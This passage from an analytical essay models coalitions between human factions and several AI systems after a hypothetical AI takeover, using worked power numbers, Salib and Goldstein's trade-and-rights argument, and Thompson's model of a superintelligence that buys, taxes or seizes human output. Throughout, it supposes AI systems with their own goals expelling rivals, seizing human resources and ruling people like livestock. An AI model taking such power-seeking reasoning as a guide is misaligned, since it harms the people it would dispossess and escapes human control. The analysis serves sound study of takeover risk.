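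A human faction might therefore be useful even if much weaker than any of the AI systems. If the two weaker systems had powers of 3.9 and 4, the humans would need a power only slightly greater than 0.1. They could also join the two strongest systems if those two were closer in power. With AI powers of 3, 4.5 and 5 and a human power of 1, the humans would rule with the two strongest systems, and the weakest would get nothing.

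More power can also hurt the humans, as with the fourth player in the earlier example. If h is between 5 and 12, they get nothing.

#### If the humans become weaker

If h falls from 1.5 to 0.8 after the humans have helped expel the strongest AI, the AI with 4 becomes stronger than its two partners, whose combined strength is 3.8. It can then expel both and take everything.

This can happen even if the humans lose nothing. If the AI systems grow and the humans don't, the gap between the two systems grows too. Once their powers have risen by half, to 4.5 and 6, the weaker system and the humans, who have 1.5, can only match the stronger system. If the systems grow any further, the strongest member can expel the others.

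An AI system that foresaw this would be reluctant to rely on the humans. If the AI with 3 expected h to fall below 1, it would have reason to keep the AI with 5 in the coalition instead. A human faction might therefore need to show both that it was useful and that its power would last.

The two AIs allied with the humans might also try to seize the humans' resources. If the AI with 4 took the humans' 1.5, it would have 5.5 and could expel the AI with 3. If the AI with 3 took the 1.5 instead, it would have 4.5 and could expel the AI with 4. Each AI therefore has a reason to defend the humans against the other, if it notices an attack in time.

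An uneven division of the spoils could also break up the coalition. If the members took over the defeated AI's power of 5, the AI with 4 could safely take no more than 2.75 of it, only slightly above its proportional share of 2.35.

#### What the example assumes

The humans' place in the winning coalition depends on distrust between the AI systems. The systems with 3 and 4 would not need the humans if they could make binding promises to each other, or if the defeated AI could still fight.

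A second assumption is that the humans can add 1.5 to either side. Much of their power would probably come from AI they trusted. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, abramdemski warned that if the best AIs all belonged to one hostile alliance, they could withhold the defensive technology people asked for or supply a poor version of it.

A human faction might instead use a trustworthy AI from a developer slightly behind the leaders. Kokotajlo feared that an AI six months behind would lose, and was more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Davidson thought that even a six-month delay might be acceptable, because an AI takeover would take years, as would building physical defences. In the worked example, the strength of such an AI would count towards h.

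### Trade as a reason not to attack

The worked example concerns a fixed prize, but humans and AI systems might have another reason to cooperate if they could produce more together than apart. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that the law let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They consider AIs that have their own goals, reason strategically and are roughly as capable as people, give or take a wide margin.

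They start with a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can attack the other or leave it alone. The amounts are illustrative.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attacker would leave no court in which the other side could sue.

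Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. In one version of their game, this right raises what obedient AIs get from 0 to 1,500, while humans who exploit them get 3,500. Both sides prefer this outcome, since the AIs would get only 1,000 by fighting back and the humans only 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone. But if attacking a passive opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split could give both sides at least as much as those alternatives. The AIs might also expect humans to withdraw the right later, since it leaves humans with less and brings them no new wealth.

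Contracts for ordinary goods and services are different because both parties gain and a court can enforce them. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than either could get from a successful attack, so both do better by continuing to trade.

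This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more exchanges, but a large enough discount would defeat the argument. If each exchange is worth 99.9 per cent as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − 0.999), or 3,000, which is less than 5,000. For the argument to hold, the discount per exchange has to be below 0.06 per cent, which may be realistic if exchanges are frequent or become more valuable over time.

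Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium when trade is possible. If one side expects the other to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade, so peace requires each side to expect peace from the other. Salib and Goldstein argue that law could help by giving millions of separate people and institutions a shared expectation about how to behave.

Some studies have found that trade goes with less conflict. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This supports the idea that commerce can change people's attitudes towards an opponent, but it is weaker evidence about AI systems, whose dependence on human goods might end much sooner.

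#### Several AI systems instead of one

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player, which leaves out alliances between humans and some of the AIs. If there were several AI systems, a human faction could use contracts to give one of them a steady income that it would lose in a takeover. Other AIs would then have to offer that system more to join them. But the contract would not restrain the other AIs, and a winning coalition of them could seize the property of both the human faction and its AI partner.

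The proposal also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour might stay valuable even if AIs were better at every task, because an AI would lose more by doing a simple job itself than by paying a person to do it. They accept that if humans eventually had nothing worth buying, AIs would again do best by seizing their resources. They also exclude AIs so powerful that they could reliably defeat humanity.

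### Would a stronger AI trade or tax?

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson does analyse a superintelligence that is too strong to punish. Thompson assumes that it cares nothing for human welfare but wants something people produce, such as zinc for making paperclips. The table shows what it does in four situations, starting with the one most favourable to humans.

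| Situation | What the AI does | When this holds |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishment costs humans less than tolerating the theft |
| Humans can move to a rival AI's territory | Takes only part of the zinc | The AI is patient and its rivals take less |
| One AI controls everyone | Taxes production | The AI is patient |
| The AI has only one chance to take the zinc | Pays in advance | The AI is patient enough to wait for delivery |

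The second situation requires several AIs that don't cooperate, each controlling its own area. People can then take some of their productive capacity elsewhere if the local AI steals too much. If the AIs collude, moving away protects no one. A winning coalition that had just divided the Earth might well agree not to compete for people, although each member would then have a reason to cheat.

In the third situation, the AI compares a large theft now with a steady income from tax. Let S be what it gets by taking everything, s what it gets in each later period after doing so, and T what it gets from tax in each period. With δ again measuring patience, the AI prefers tax when

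δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 10, s is 2 and T is 6. The AI gains 4 by taking everything now but loses 4 in every later period, so it chooses to tax if δ is at least 1/2. Thompson thinks an AI would probably be very patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

Patience helps only if people remain productive enough. If the AI could replace them with machines that earned it 7 per period from the same land and energy, seizing everything would give it 10 now and 7 in each later period, compared with 6 per period from tax, so it would seize everything however patient it was. Thompson rules this out by assuming that s is less than T. Like Salib and Goldstein, Thompson expects an AI to leave some work to people because its own computing power has better uses. But this argument fails if the resources that support a person could support a machine that does more of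 that work.

In the last situation, people produce only what they need for themselves until the AI pays them. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has produced yet. It pays in advance if the discounted value of the future delivery is at least what it could get by ignoring humans and looking for zinc elsewhere. Otherwise it leaves them alone at a subsistence level. This assumes that people can refuse to work and that the AI doesn't want their land or anything else it could take without their help.

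Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot move to a rival, and the AI is impatient. Thompson also mentions a fourth possibility, that the AI no longer wants anything people produce, and suggests that humans might give it something in return for not harming them. But they would need something it wanted and a way to make it keep the bargain.

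A taxed population is not part of a winning coalition. Its members survive because they are useful to the owner of their output, much as livestock do, and they have no power to demand a larger share. Thompson considers even enslavement compatible with the model, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised production. This protection is much weaker than what the human faction has in the worked example, where an AI partner would lose its place in the coalition if the humans lost theirs.

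### Would one faction's place protect other people?

Including one human faction in the winning coalition may do little for everyone else. At Vienna, France gained a place in an alliance because it had an army, but Saxony still lost territory. Similarly, AI systems that needed a particular government's soldiers or a company's data centres could reward its leaders and take land from other people. The faction might even help them, since it would receive a share of what they took.

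AI systems might also prefer a weaker human faction to a stronger one. Suppose the earlier example, with AI powers of 3, 4 and 5, has two human factions, with powers of 1.5 and 1.2. Either faction could stop the AI with power 4 from expelling the AI with power 3. The AIs therefore choose the faction with power 1.2, because it takes a smaller share, and leave the other out.

| Human factions | Share of the faction with 1.2 | Share of the faction with 1.5 |
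|---|---|---|
| Separate | 15% | 0 |
| United, sharing in proportion to power | 12% | 15% |

The two factions would get almost twice as much in total by uniting, about 28 per cent of the prize. But under a proportional split, the smaller one would get slightly less than it could by joining the AI systems alone, so it has reason to refuse. The larger faction could win it over by accepting a smaller share. For example, the smaller could receive 16 per cent and the larger 12 per cent.

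Even that agreement would cover only the two factions. If other people had no power to add, the AI systems would have no reason to give them anything, and those people would depend on the factions' willingness to share.
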